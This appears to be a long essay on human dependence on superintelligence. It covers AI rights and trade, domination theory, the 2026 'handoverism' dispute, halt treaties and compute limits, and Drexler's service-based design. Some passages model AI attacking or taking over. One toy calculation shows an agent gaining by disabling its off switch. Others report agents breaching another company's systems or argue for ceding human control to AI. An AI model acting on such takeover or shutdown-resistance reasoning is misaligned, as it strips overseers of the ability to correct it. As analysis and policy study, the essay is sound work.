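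Grace recognises that if there is an obvious line between people and machines, each machine can guess which side the others will take, so they can attack without first conspiring. She thinks people would be safer among many different kinds of machine and human-machine mixtures, all under one body of law. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly recommends that people and machines live intermingled so that many alliances include both.

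Trade, law and property would not protect people if one agent were more powerful than everyone else combined. Grace says such an agent "need not worry about the law", and Assadi concedes this too. Laws and property rights hold only while someone can punish those who break them, and nobody could punish a system with a decisive strategic advantage. If there were instead a hundred roughly equal systems, the others could punish one that stole.

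### Would rights for AI make peace pay?

Under present law, AI systems are property, and their owners may delete or retrain them. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein argue that this makes conflict more likely. An AI whose owner dislikes its goals can expect to be shut down, so it has little to lose by attacking, and people who realise this have a reason to attack first.

Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If people and the AI ignore each other, each side gets 3,000. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

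The proposed solution is to let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. An AI could then sell a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking, so even an AI that didn't care about people would do better by keeping the peace.

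That total values distant trades as much as the next one. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally only mean more trades were needed, but a large enough discount defeats the argument. If there is a 0.1% chance after each trade that trading will end for good, the expected total is 3 / 0.001, or 3,000, even if both sides are willing to trade forever. An attack worth 5,000 is then the better choice. For peace to be worth more, the chance has to be below 0.06%, unless the trades become more valuable over time. Each side must also trust the other to stay peaceful. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome even with rights, because a side that expects an attack is better off attacking too.

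The terms of any peace also depend on each side's chance of winning a war and how much the war would destroy. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Both should prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI instead had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, it could expect about 94% from fighting, so people could get at most about 6% in a deal. If the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, it would have no reason to leave people anything.

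Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would achieve nothing with a very powerful AI that had nothing to gain from trade. Rights could even help a weaker AI become that powerful, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. They would therefore ban such spending and punish violations with fines or trade restrictions. These rules are sensible while courts can still collect the fines, but they would be least useful once an AI had secretly broken them and become too powerful to punish.

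### Bees, wolves and ants

Some animals of very unequal strength get along without courts or contracts. People could wipe out honeybees but protect them instead, because bees pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves roam near their young. The wolves could easily eat the young but leave them alone, apparently because they find rodents more easily around the monkeys. The monkeys may get some protection from other predators. Salib and Goldstein mention small cleaner fish that safely enter predators' mouths to eat debris off their teeth.

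In each case, the weaker animal provides something the stronger one can't easily get elsewhere. If farmers had a cheap machine that pollinated crops better than bees do, they would have much less reason to protect bees. The geladas are also protected because a herd of adults can drive off an attacking wolf. Dodos had neither kind of protection, and people wiped them out.

A common objection to the hope of trading with AI is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) disputes the usual explanation that ants have nothing to offer. According to Assadi's summary of her argument, ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning pipes, and the main obstacle is that people can't communicate with them. That obstacle wouldn't apply to AI systems, which can communicate with people. But communication doesn't guarantee payment, since a sheepdog understands the farmer's instructions and still gets none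 of the money from the sheep.

At first, people would have plenty to offer a superintelligence. They own the land, the power stations and the chip factories, and they are still better than robots at many physical tasks. But Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trading resources protects people only until the resources are sold, and that after that, human work has to be worth something. They speculate that AI trained on human writing might prefer that people do certain jobs, as human audiences prefer human athletes.

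People could also deter an attack by threatening to destroy something many AI systems need. Salib and Goldstein suggest a mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI attacked. Losing those chips would be a modest setback for people but a disaster for many AI systems. The threat would work until AI systems could disable the mechanism or build their own factories.

### Protection that the powerful can withdraw

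The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a single superintelligence that people can neither punish nor escape. It might still tax people instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Suppose that seizing everything would bring it 100 units this year and 10 in every later year, while taxes would bring 30 every year. The superintelligence would do better by taxing if it values income a year from now at more than about 78% of income today. A machine that expects to last for thousands of years should be patient enough. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires both an impatient superintelligence and people who can't punish or escape it.

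But this assumes that people's work is worth more to the superintelligence than the land they occupy. If it could clear the farms, build solar plants and factories, and earn 50 units a year without people, it would gain by evicting them. A patient ruler would then have more reason to evict them, because it would care more about the future years of higher income. Thompson's argument has the same weakness when people and machines need the same energy or land, because it relies on comparative advantage to keep human work valuable.

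Even if the superintelligence chose to tax people, they would still depend on it completely by the test for dependence. They might live well for centuries, then lose everything when it found a more efficient source of whatever they produced, and they could do nothing to prevent that. A contract or title deed would record what the superintelligence currently allowed, and it could change its mind.

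Trade and law make people less dependent on an AI only if someone can make it worse off for breaking the bargain. An AI that needs human engineers to run its power stations has to take their wishes into account. An AI with 99 rivals that would punish it for theft also has to take people's wishes into account, but people would then depend on the rivals continuing to uphold the law. This second case would count against the claim that humanity's future depends on a single superintelligence, but not against the claim that it depends on AIs collectively.

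These protections would be easiest to establish while AI systems still need human labour and human-owned chips. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems rights by the time AI first becomes a serious threat, and would rather do it too early than too late. A government that waited longer might have nothing left to bargain with.

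## Would dependence be bad if the superintelligence were benevolent?

People might live long, comfortable lives under a superintelligence that took a modest tax and otherwise left them alone, though nobody could make it keep treating them this way. Sparrow thinks this would still be a disaster, because he objects to the machine's power over people, which would be just as great if the machine were kind.

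The objection depends on what freedom is. On one common view, which philosophers call negative liberty, people are free as long as nobody prevents them from doing what they want. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose "republican" theory Sparrow adopts, thinks freedom also requires that nobody dominates them. In his definition, one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Interference is arbitrary when the agent can choose whether to interfere without having to consider other people's interests and opinions. A parliament that taxes people interferes with them, but it doesn't dominate them if they can contest the tax and vote its members out.

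Pettit argues that a bridled horse isn't free even when its rider lets it go wherever it likes, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, breaks Sparrow's argument into premises, roughly like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
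4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.

Therefore people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The argument applies equally to a hundred superintelligences that together have people in their power, so it is relevant to the collective claim as well as the single-agent claim. But it applies only to dependence through power, because an obedient system doesn't dominate anyone, however much people rely on it.

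### Would kindness be enough?

A friendly machine might interfere with people only when doing so was in their interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Following Pettit, he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if the people it affects can effectively contest its use.

The machine might instead ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit, but that a government has to do more than listen. If its reasons don't convince the citizens, they must be able to stop it and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If they are right, it would consult people only for as long as it wanted to.

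The superintelligence's designers might try to guarantee that it would always want to be benevolent. Sparrow answers that people are still at a machine's mercy if it would succeed in harming them should it ever want to. To leave them free, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a machine, and he isn't sure that something with such fixed desires would count as an agent at all. Fixing its goals permanently would also make any mistake in them permanent, such as a slight difference between its idea of people's interests and their own.

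Luck has a good answer to the point about agency, which is that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents. So a machine with unchangeable goodwill is at least conceivable, though that doesn't make it easier to build or correct.

Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test, which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Nobody could do that with a superintelligence. People would have a strong incentive to please it, much as dogs please their owners, and worrying about how it might react would make it harder for them to plan. Sparrow expects many women and many employees to recognise the situation, because they have lived or worked with someone who could make trouble for them on a whim. These harms would arise even if the machine never did anything unkind. He allows that people might sometimes be right to agree to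 become an AI's pets, but thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular.

### Is domination always bad?

Luck suspects that Sparrow's argument proves too much. If an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God existed, people couldn't overthrow God or meet God as an equal. God's goodness wouldn't remove the capacity to interfere, just as a machine's friendliness wouldn't. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore hope that God doesn't exist. People who hope that God does exist, whether or not they believe it, have to reject one of the premises.

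Luck would change the first premise, and supports the change with a story that has two endings. In both, humanity transforms itself with the help of a friendly superintelligence, grows decadent, and decides to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten its luxury. In one ending, the AI can't act against humanity's interests, and people destroy or subjugate all other sentient life. In the other, it can, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, even though it dominates people. On this view, people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more than freedom from domination.

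Neither God nor parents are much like a superintelligence. God in Luck's example is perfectly good by definition, but engineers would have to make a machine good, and everyone else would partly have to trust that they had. Parents' power ends when children grow up, and until then a court can remove children from abusive parents. A superintelligence might rule forever with no court above it. Luck accepts that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are, and isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people.

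The story about the aliens is more persuasive, because most people agree that someone should be able to stop a massacre. But an AI that could block interstellar attacks and do nothing else would have been enough. The story supports giving a machine a veto over atrocities, which is much less power than Sparrow has in mind.

Losing power isn't always a misfortune. British aristocrats lost most of their political power as the country industrialised, but many of them stayed rich, and few people now regret the change. However, the aristocrats became citizens with the same vote and the same courts as everyone else. They stopped dominating other people without anyone starting to dominate them, so their example gives us little reason to think that people would be fine if they became something closer to pets.

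### Could people correct it or switch it off?

Sparrow's argument assumes that people couldn't stop the machine. Luck quotes a definition by the philosophers Arnold and Harris, under which power is arbitrary unless effective rules reliably give the people it affects control over its use. By that definition, a system that people could really correct or switch off wouldn't dominate them, however intelligent it was.

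An off switch would prevent domination only if it worked even when the superintelligence resisted. Suppose developers trained a superintelligence to accept correction, and it let people turn it off whenever they asked, although it could have refused. By Sparrow's standard it would still dominate them, because the switch would work only with its permission. Human governments also rely on goodwill, since most presidents leave office without a fight. But if a president refuses to go, soldiers and officials can remove them. No comparable group could remove a system with a decisive strategic advantage.

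People would also have to know when to use the switch. In the invented example used earlier to measure dependence, a hostile agent left people with a 10% chance of a good future. Suppose switching it off would raise this to 70%. If the agent is clever enough to seem friendly, and people recognise it as hostile only one time in four, their chance is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10%, or 25%. Even a switch that worked perfectly would then add only 15 percentage points, compared with 60 if people always recognised a hostile agent.

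As Minsky foresaw, people who relied on the system for food, electricity and medicine might put up with a great deal before turning it off, because they could lose all three. And if only a president or a chief executive could use the off switch, that person would dominate everybody else.

### What could a single authority do that rivals can't?

An off switch can also defeat the purpose of a powerful machine. Two countries that set one up to enforce a disarmament treaty would gain little if either country could turn it off and start building missiles.

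Bostrom's case for a good singleton centres on this kind of problem. He thinks a world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to solve some problems. Arms races waste enormous resources even when they don't end in war, and future weapons could make them fatal. A race to colonise space could burn up resources that everyone would have been better off saving, as a model by Robin Hanson predicts. Competition can also push life to evolve in directions nobody would choose, since the traits that spread fastest aren't always worth having. A singleton could change which traits succeed. A singleton set up in advance could also prevent a worse one. It could stop a state or a small group from using a technological breakthrough to harm everyone else, and share the gains more fairly.

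Republicanism also offers an argument for a singleton, although Bostrom doesn't make it. A farmer in Kenya has no vote in the countries whose leaders could start a nuclear war, and no other way to contest their decisions. On Pettit's account, those leaders already have something like dominating power over the farmer. An authority that disarmed them might remove more domination than it created. In a passage that Luck quotes, Pettit wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain the kind of state he recommends.

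However, Bostrom warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, with no neighbouring states to limit the damage. A good singleton might reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad one would have no reason to. Bostrom adds that a singleton might bring extra layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to impose one on powerful countries could be very dangerous. Trying to prevent one can also be dangerous.

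The benefits on Bostrom's list come from coordination, and a ruling machine is only one way to get it. A democratic world republic could use a superintelligence to check that everyone was keeping a treaty and still be able to replace the machine. In the disarmament example, the switch could require both countries to agree, so that neither could cheat alone but together they would stay in control. Bostrom's case therefore supports an authority that no single country can stop, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole should be unable to stop it.

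### The dispute of November 2026

By late 2026, AI executives were arguing about this in public. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued against what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace people as the driving force of society. He said the consensus exists "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture on 18 November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

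The writer Ruxandra Teslo had met the same attitude in San Francisco. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), she describes an employee of a big AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other. She found that many people there regarded it as one of the better possibilities. This view is usually called "handoverism". *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it. The estimate is an opponent's impression, not a survey result, so the true share could be quite different.

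On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that, according to people familiar with internal discussions, some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills contrasted this with remarks by rival executives. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. If curing cancer meant losing all control and voice in that future, he said, that was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

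Mills also listed past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that letting AI govern was "a terrible idea", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. An Axios spokesperson stood by the report, according to Castro (2026) in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

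Amodei was more favourable to letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought this was clearly desirable in many cases and expected it to save many lives. But according to 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), he thought people might want to keep doing some things themselves, even where AI did them better, to understand and keep hold of what matters to them. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quoted him accusing unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

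The report and the denial can both be true, since Mills was mainly describing some employees' views and Amodei was describing his own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams thinks one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times noted that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks. Amodei and Altman both called handing society over to AI a terrible idea.

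The best argument for handing over authority is that AI would get better results. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads every year. If AI drivers would halve that number, insisting on human drivers would mean about 600,000 more deaths a year, many of them passengers and pedestrians who had no say. Supporters expect the same to become true of medicine, disaster prevention and eventually government. The blogger Scott Alexander, as quoted by Teslo, writes that if people had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested, and for letting it change its values as it reflects so that today's moral mistakes don't become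 permanent.

Opponents can accept the whole argument about cars and still reject dependence on a superintelligence. Driving has a goal that nearly everyone shares, and researchers can compare millions of journeys with and without AI. There is only one human civilisation, so nobody can test different rulers and compare the results. People also disagree about what a good future would be, and for many of them it includes deciding that for themselves. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough, and at what point most of humanity would have consented to its rule.

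Consent is also a difficulty for Amodei. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking people whether to build such a technology at all. Amodei has suggested that a group of democratic governments might jointly oversee it, but he said this would be "the work of years". Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive next year.

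### Tasks, decisions and the power to take them back

Much of the quarrel comes from using one word, "handover", for very different arrangements.

| What people hand over | Example | What they keep |
|---|---|---|
| A task | An AI designs a cancer drug | They choose the goal and decide whether to use the drug |
| A decision they can take back | An AI sets interest rates under a law that parliament can repeal | They can overrule the AI or replace it |
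| The power to take decisions back | An AI governs and nobody can remove it | Whatever the AI allows them |

On Pettit's account, an AI dominates people only in the last case. Alexander's proposal to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction seems to fit that case. Amodei's remark about life-critical cases could fit either of the other two. Mowshowitz points out that people who use AI to write software are already leaving some decisions to it.

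Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks doesn't quite match the one in the table. Setting interest rates is part of governing, but a parliament could let an AI do it for a year and then change its mind. Building the next AI system is a task, and it might be impossible to undo. Amodei seems to recognise this. He wrote that people may want limits on AI that improves itself, though he didn't say where the limit should be, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic credits Claude with more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September.

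People can also lose the power to take a decision back from an AI without choosing to give that power up. If an AI sets interest rates for thirty years, the economists who once knew how to do it will have retired, and banks will have built systems around how the AI sets rates. Parliament could still repeal the law that put the AI in charge, but might not dare to. One precaution is to take the decision back regularly while that is still easy, for instance by having people set the rates for one month every year. When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, it helped that some of its staff could still do the work by hand.

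Might people ever do better to give up the power for good? They might if they were likely to misuse it, as in Luck's story. Let b be the chance that the AI is a bad ruler, c the chance that people would remove a bad one, and m the chance that they would remove a good one by mistake. If the two kinds of removal matter equally, keeping the power is better when

b × c > (1 − b) × m.

Suppose people would remove a bad ruler 60% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. If there is a 10% chance that the AI is bad, they have a 6% chance of removing a bad ruler and a 4.5% chance of removing a good one, so they should keep the power to remove it. If there is only a 1% chance that the AI is bad, those figures are 0.6% and about 5%, so they would do better to give up that power. Giving it up permanently therefore requires great confidence in the AI. It requires even more if people could reinstate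 a good ruler they had removed by mistake, or if they value governing themselves for its own sake, as Sparrow does.

That confidence would have to come from experience, and people can gain it without giving anything up. They could let a system make decisions for fifty years, keep the ability to overrule it, and then decide whether to make the arrangement permanent. If they made it permanent at the start, neither they nor their grandchildren could undo it. Waiting would do harm if people used their veto badly in the meantime, but an AI wouldn't need permanent power to cure diseases or drive cars.

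## Can people choose to avoid this dependence?

The surest way to avoid giving a superintelligence permanent power is never to build one. Many people think this is no longer possible. Someone who calls dependence on a superintelligence inevitable may mean either that somebody will build one or that people will depend on it once it exists, and an argument for one of these claims doesn't support the other.

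Humanity's future would depend on a superintelligence if somebody built one and it overpowered people. Even if competition makes it certain that somebody will build one, it might not have goals of its own, or people might be able to refuse it money and machines. If any superintelligence would certainly overpower people, they might still not build one, and they would have a strong reason not to. Someone who puts the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence at 80%, and the chance that it would then overpower people at 50%, should put the chance of dependence at 40%. An international halt could lower the first figure, and a safer design could lower the second.

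Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think a superintelligence built with current methods would disempower humanity, but they also think governments could prevent anyone from building it. The engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to reach superintelligent ability without putting people in its power. Some adherents of what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do nearly all human work, but think people will remain in the economy as owners and consumers.

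### Will somebody build it anyway?

A laboratory that stops alone loses customers and staff while its rivals carry on. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic argued in 2026, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, that a laboratory halting alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Countries are in a similar position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

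Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by racing whatever the others do, so an agreement to slow down needs penalties. A laboratory that fears losing control of its own system, however, might prefer a slowdown by everyone to winning the race, and would mainly need assurance that the others were slowing down too. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", which sounds more like the second case. But public statements are weak evidence of what companies want. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that Anthropic's proposal was a genuine call to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

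In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine, O'Sullivan argues that the AI industry manufactures the impression that its progress is inevitable. When technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, O'Sullivan writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". Executives predict human-level AI within five to twenty years, soon enough to justify huge investments but far enough away to put off accountability. Investors then supply money, researchers follow it, and governments hold back rules that might handicap their own companies. Other kinds of AI get less funding. If the prediction comes true, it will be partly because people acted on it.

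O'Sullivan is right that money and law help determine what gets built. But a claim can be true even if the people who make it profit from it, and MIRI's researchers, who take superintelligence as seriously as anyone, want governments to forbid it. He also relies on the long record of failed predictions, which is less reassuring than it was. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years AI went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies. *On Inevitability* (2026) accepts that AI is improving very fast but still argues that superintelligence isn't inevitable. Fast progress makes it easy to believe that superintelligence is inevitable, but it isn't evidence that governments couldn't stop the work.

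Because of competition, stopping would take joint action, which countries have sometimes managed. They phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and they banned biological weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 paper from MIRI, cites both cases but warns that those technologies often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful. Relying on trust is also risky. The ban on biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

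### What would an enforceable halt need?

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* distinguishes a halt from an "off switch". A halt is a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, which might last decades. The off switch consists of the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments impose a halt. People who disagree about the danger could agree to build the off switch first, because building it would not commit anyone to using it.

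Computing power is the most promising thing to control. It is harder to hide than an algorithm, which fits on a memory stick. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

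In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty on this basis for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
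| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The limits are strict enough to prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, although people could keep using existing models. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the monitored range and two years to reach the prohibited one.

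Intelligence agencies would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need to tell whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones. That would probably require regular physical access until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into the chips.

Better algorithms would gradually make fixed limits on computation ineffective. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a run that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and would no longer require approval. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes letting an international agency lower the limits to compensate. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on the algorithms, which is much harder to police because it can happen in someone's head. They would rely on interviews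 and whistleblowers, which could miss a small, loyal team.

A halt also gets harder to maintain as chips and advanced models spread, because more developers could break the agreement. If five developers could build a superintelligence and each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the agreement in a given year, the chance that all five kept it that year would be 77%. With fifty developers, it would be about 8%. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

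They believed in November 2025 that their agreement would work if countries adopted it then, but they acknowledged that the political will didn't exist. Their plan would also delay medical and economic benefits, and a body able to shut down AI projects everywhere could abuse that power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of a bad lock-in as medium under a halt and high if the United States races to dominate AI. The governing council would partly resemble Bostrom's singleton, but with authority over only one technology.

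### How much has slowing down achieved so far?

Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023. The companies have since become somewhat more willing to slow down. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its model training. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

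In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused pretraining because it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is much smaller. In a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Each week of delay therefore postpones them by less than half a day.

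The main reason is that research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms and existing models, and the run that starts in January can use what they discover in November and December, so it will produce a better model than it would have in November.

A delay by one company can change who leads but have little effect on when people face the danger, because its rivals carry on. Suppose Anthropic would have reached some dangerous capability on day 300 and its closest rival on day 310. If Anthropic is 42 days late, the capability arrives only ten days later than it would have, because the rival now gets there first. If the rival was already ahead, Anthropic's delay doesn't change when the capability first arrives.

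Amodei also committed Anthropic to an experiment. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. He proposed that the law should require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives these median estimates of how far such waits would push back two milestones, if they applied throughout the takeoff:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
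|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

A waiting period has a larger effect than a single late start because it repeats with every new model and interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next. The figures are uncertain, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

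Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself, even if it also encourages them to copy its safety practices. His objection is close to O'Sullivan's point about self-fulfilling predictions, though Mowshowitz takes the danger of superintelligence much more seriously than O'Sullivan does.

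Outsiders also can't easily tell how much a company has given up. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between training runs. After an earlier, temporary slowdown, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". The monitoring that a halt requires would also make a smaller slowdown more believable.

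### Could superintelligence be a collection of services?

If a halt fails, people might still avoid dependence by building many AI systems that each perform limited tasks, instead of a single powerful agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed a large collection of such systems, called "comprehensive AI services". One system might translate documents and another design chips. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services when people asked for them.

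Good imagined a machine that designs a better machine. In Drexler's account, AI can speed up AI research without any system improving itself, because research consists of many separate jobs, such as writing training algorithms and designing tests. Progress comes from the whole process, and people can decide what to do with the results. Agents would be one of the products, but a society that already had superintelligent services would have little need for a dangerous agent.

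Drexler also thinks limited tasks weaken the instrumental convergence thesis. A translation system may need to know a great deal about the world, but its job ends when it finishes the document, so it gains nothing by acquiring resources such as a power station. Competition might push people to let AI make split-second decisions in markets or battles, but he sees less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because people have more time to think about those and can compare advice from several systems.

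As of 2026, the evidence for this picture is mixed. AI does much of AI research while people still direct it, as Drexler expected. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later restatement, adds that developers increasingly combine several models into larger systems, and that "agentic" products mostly carry out assigned tasks. But the models have become more general. Customers can use the same model to translate a letter, write software and run a long project. They can also give an agent a goal with no natural end, such as making money, and they pay for agents that need little supervision.

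The Hugging Face attack is a harder test of Drexler's design. Hundreds of agents with limited tasks still broke into another company's systems, so a limited goal evidently doesn't guarantee limited methods. Drexler could reply that the agents apparently had no long-term plans. He could also point out that nearly all of them were copies of one model, whereas he recommends using varied systems that check each other to prevent collusion. That is a fair defence, but it also shows that a leading developer wasn't following his design.

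If developers kept to Drexler's design, no single service would decide humanity's future. The design would do less to prevent people from depending on AI services collectively. People could rely on thousands of services for food, medicine and defence, and could gradually lose influence if they stopped understanding the advice they approved. Drexler acknowledges that the services could also help people build dangerous agents or empower bad actors. Avoiding dependence this way would therefore require people to keep choosing services over agents, even when an agent was more convenient or profitable.

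### Could developers build a system that accepts correction?

A general agent might be less dangerous if it let people change its goals or stop it. But almost any goal gives an agent a reason to resist. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if people stop it, and loses 1 point if it disables its off switch. It scores higher on average by disabling the switch whenever the chance of being stopped is above 10%.

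Its designers could also award 10 points for being stopped. The agent would then have no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to repair a broken one. If they awarded 12 points, it would gain by frightening people into stopping it. Designers would need a way to make the agent want people to be able to correct it, without making it want to be corrected.

*Framework for a Hypercapable World* proposes a way to avoid this dependence. In Drexler's proposal, some systems suggest plans, people choose among them, other systems carry out small parts, and still others look for problems. Each plan includes a schedule for revising it, so correction is part of the work. A system can design one section of a railway without having any goal that depends on the government keeping the line where it is. The proposal works only if the systems have no larger goal that a revision would frustrate.

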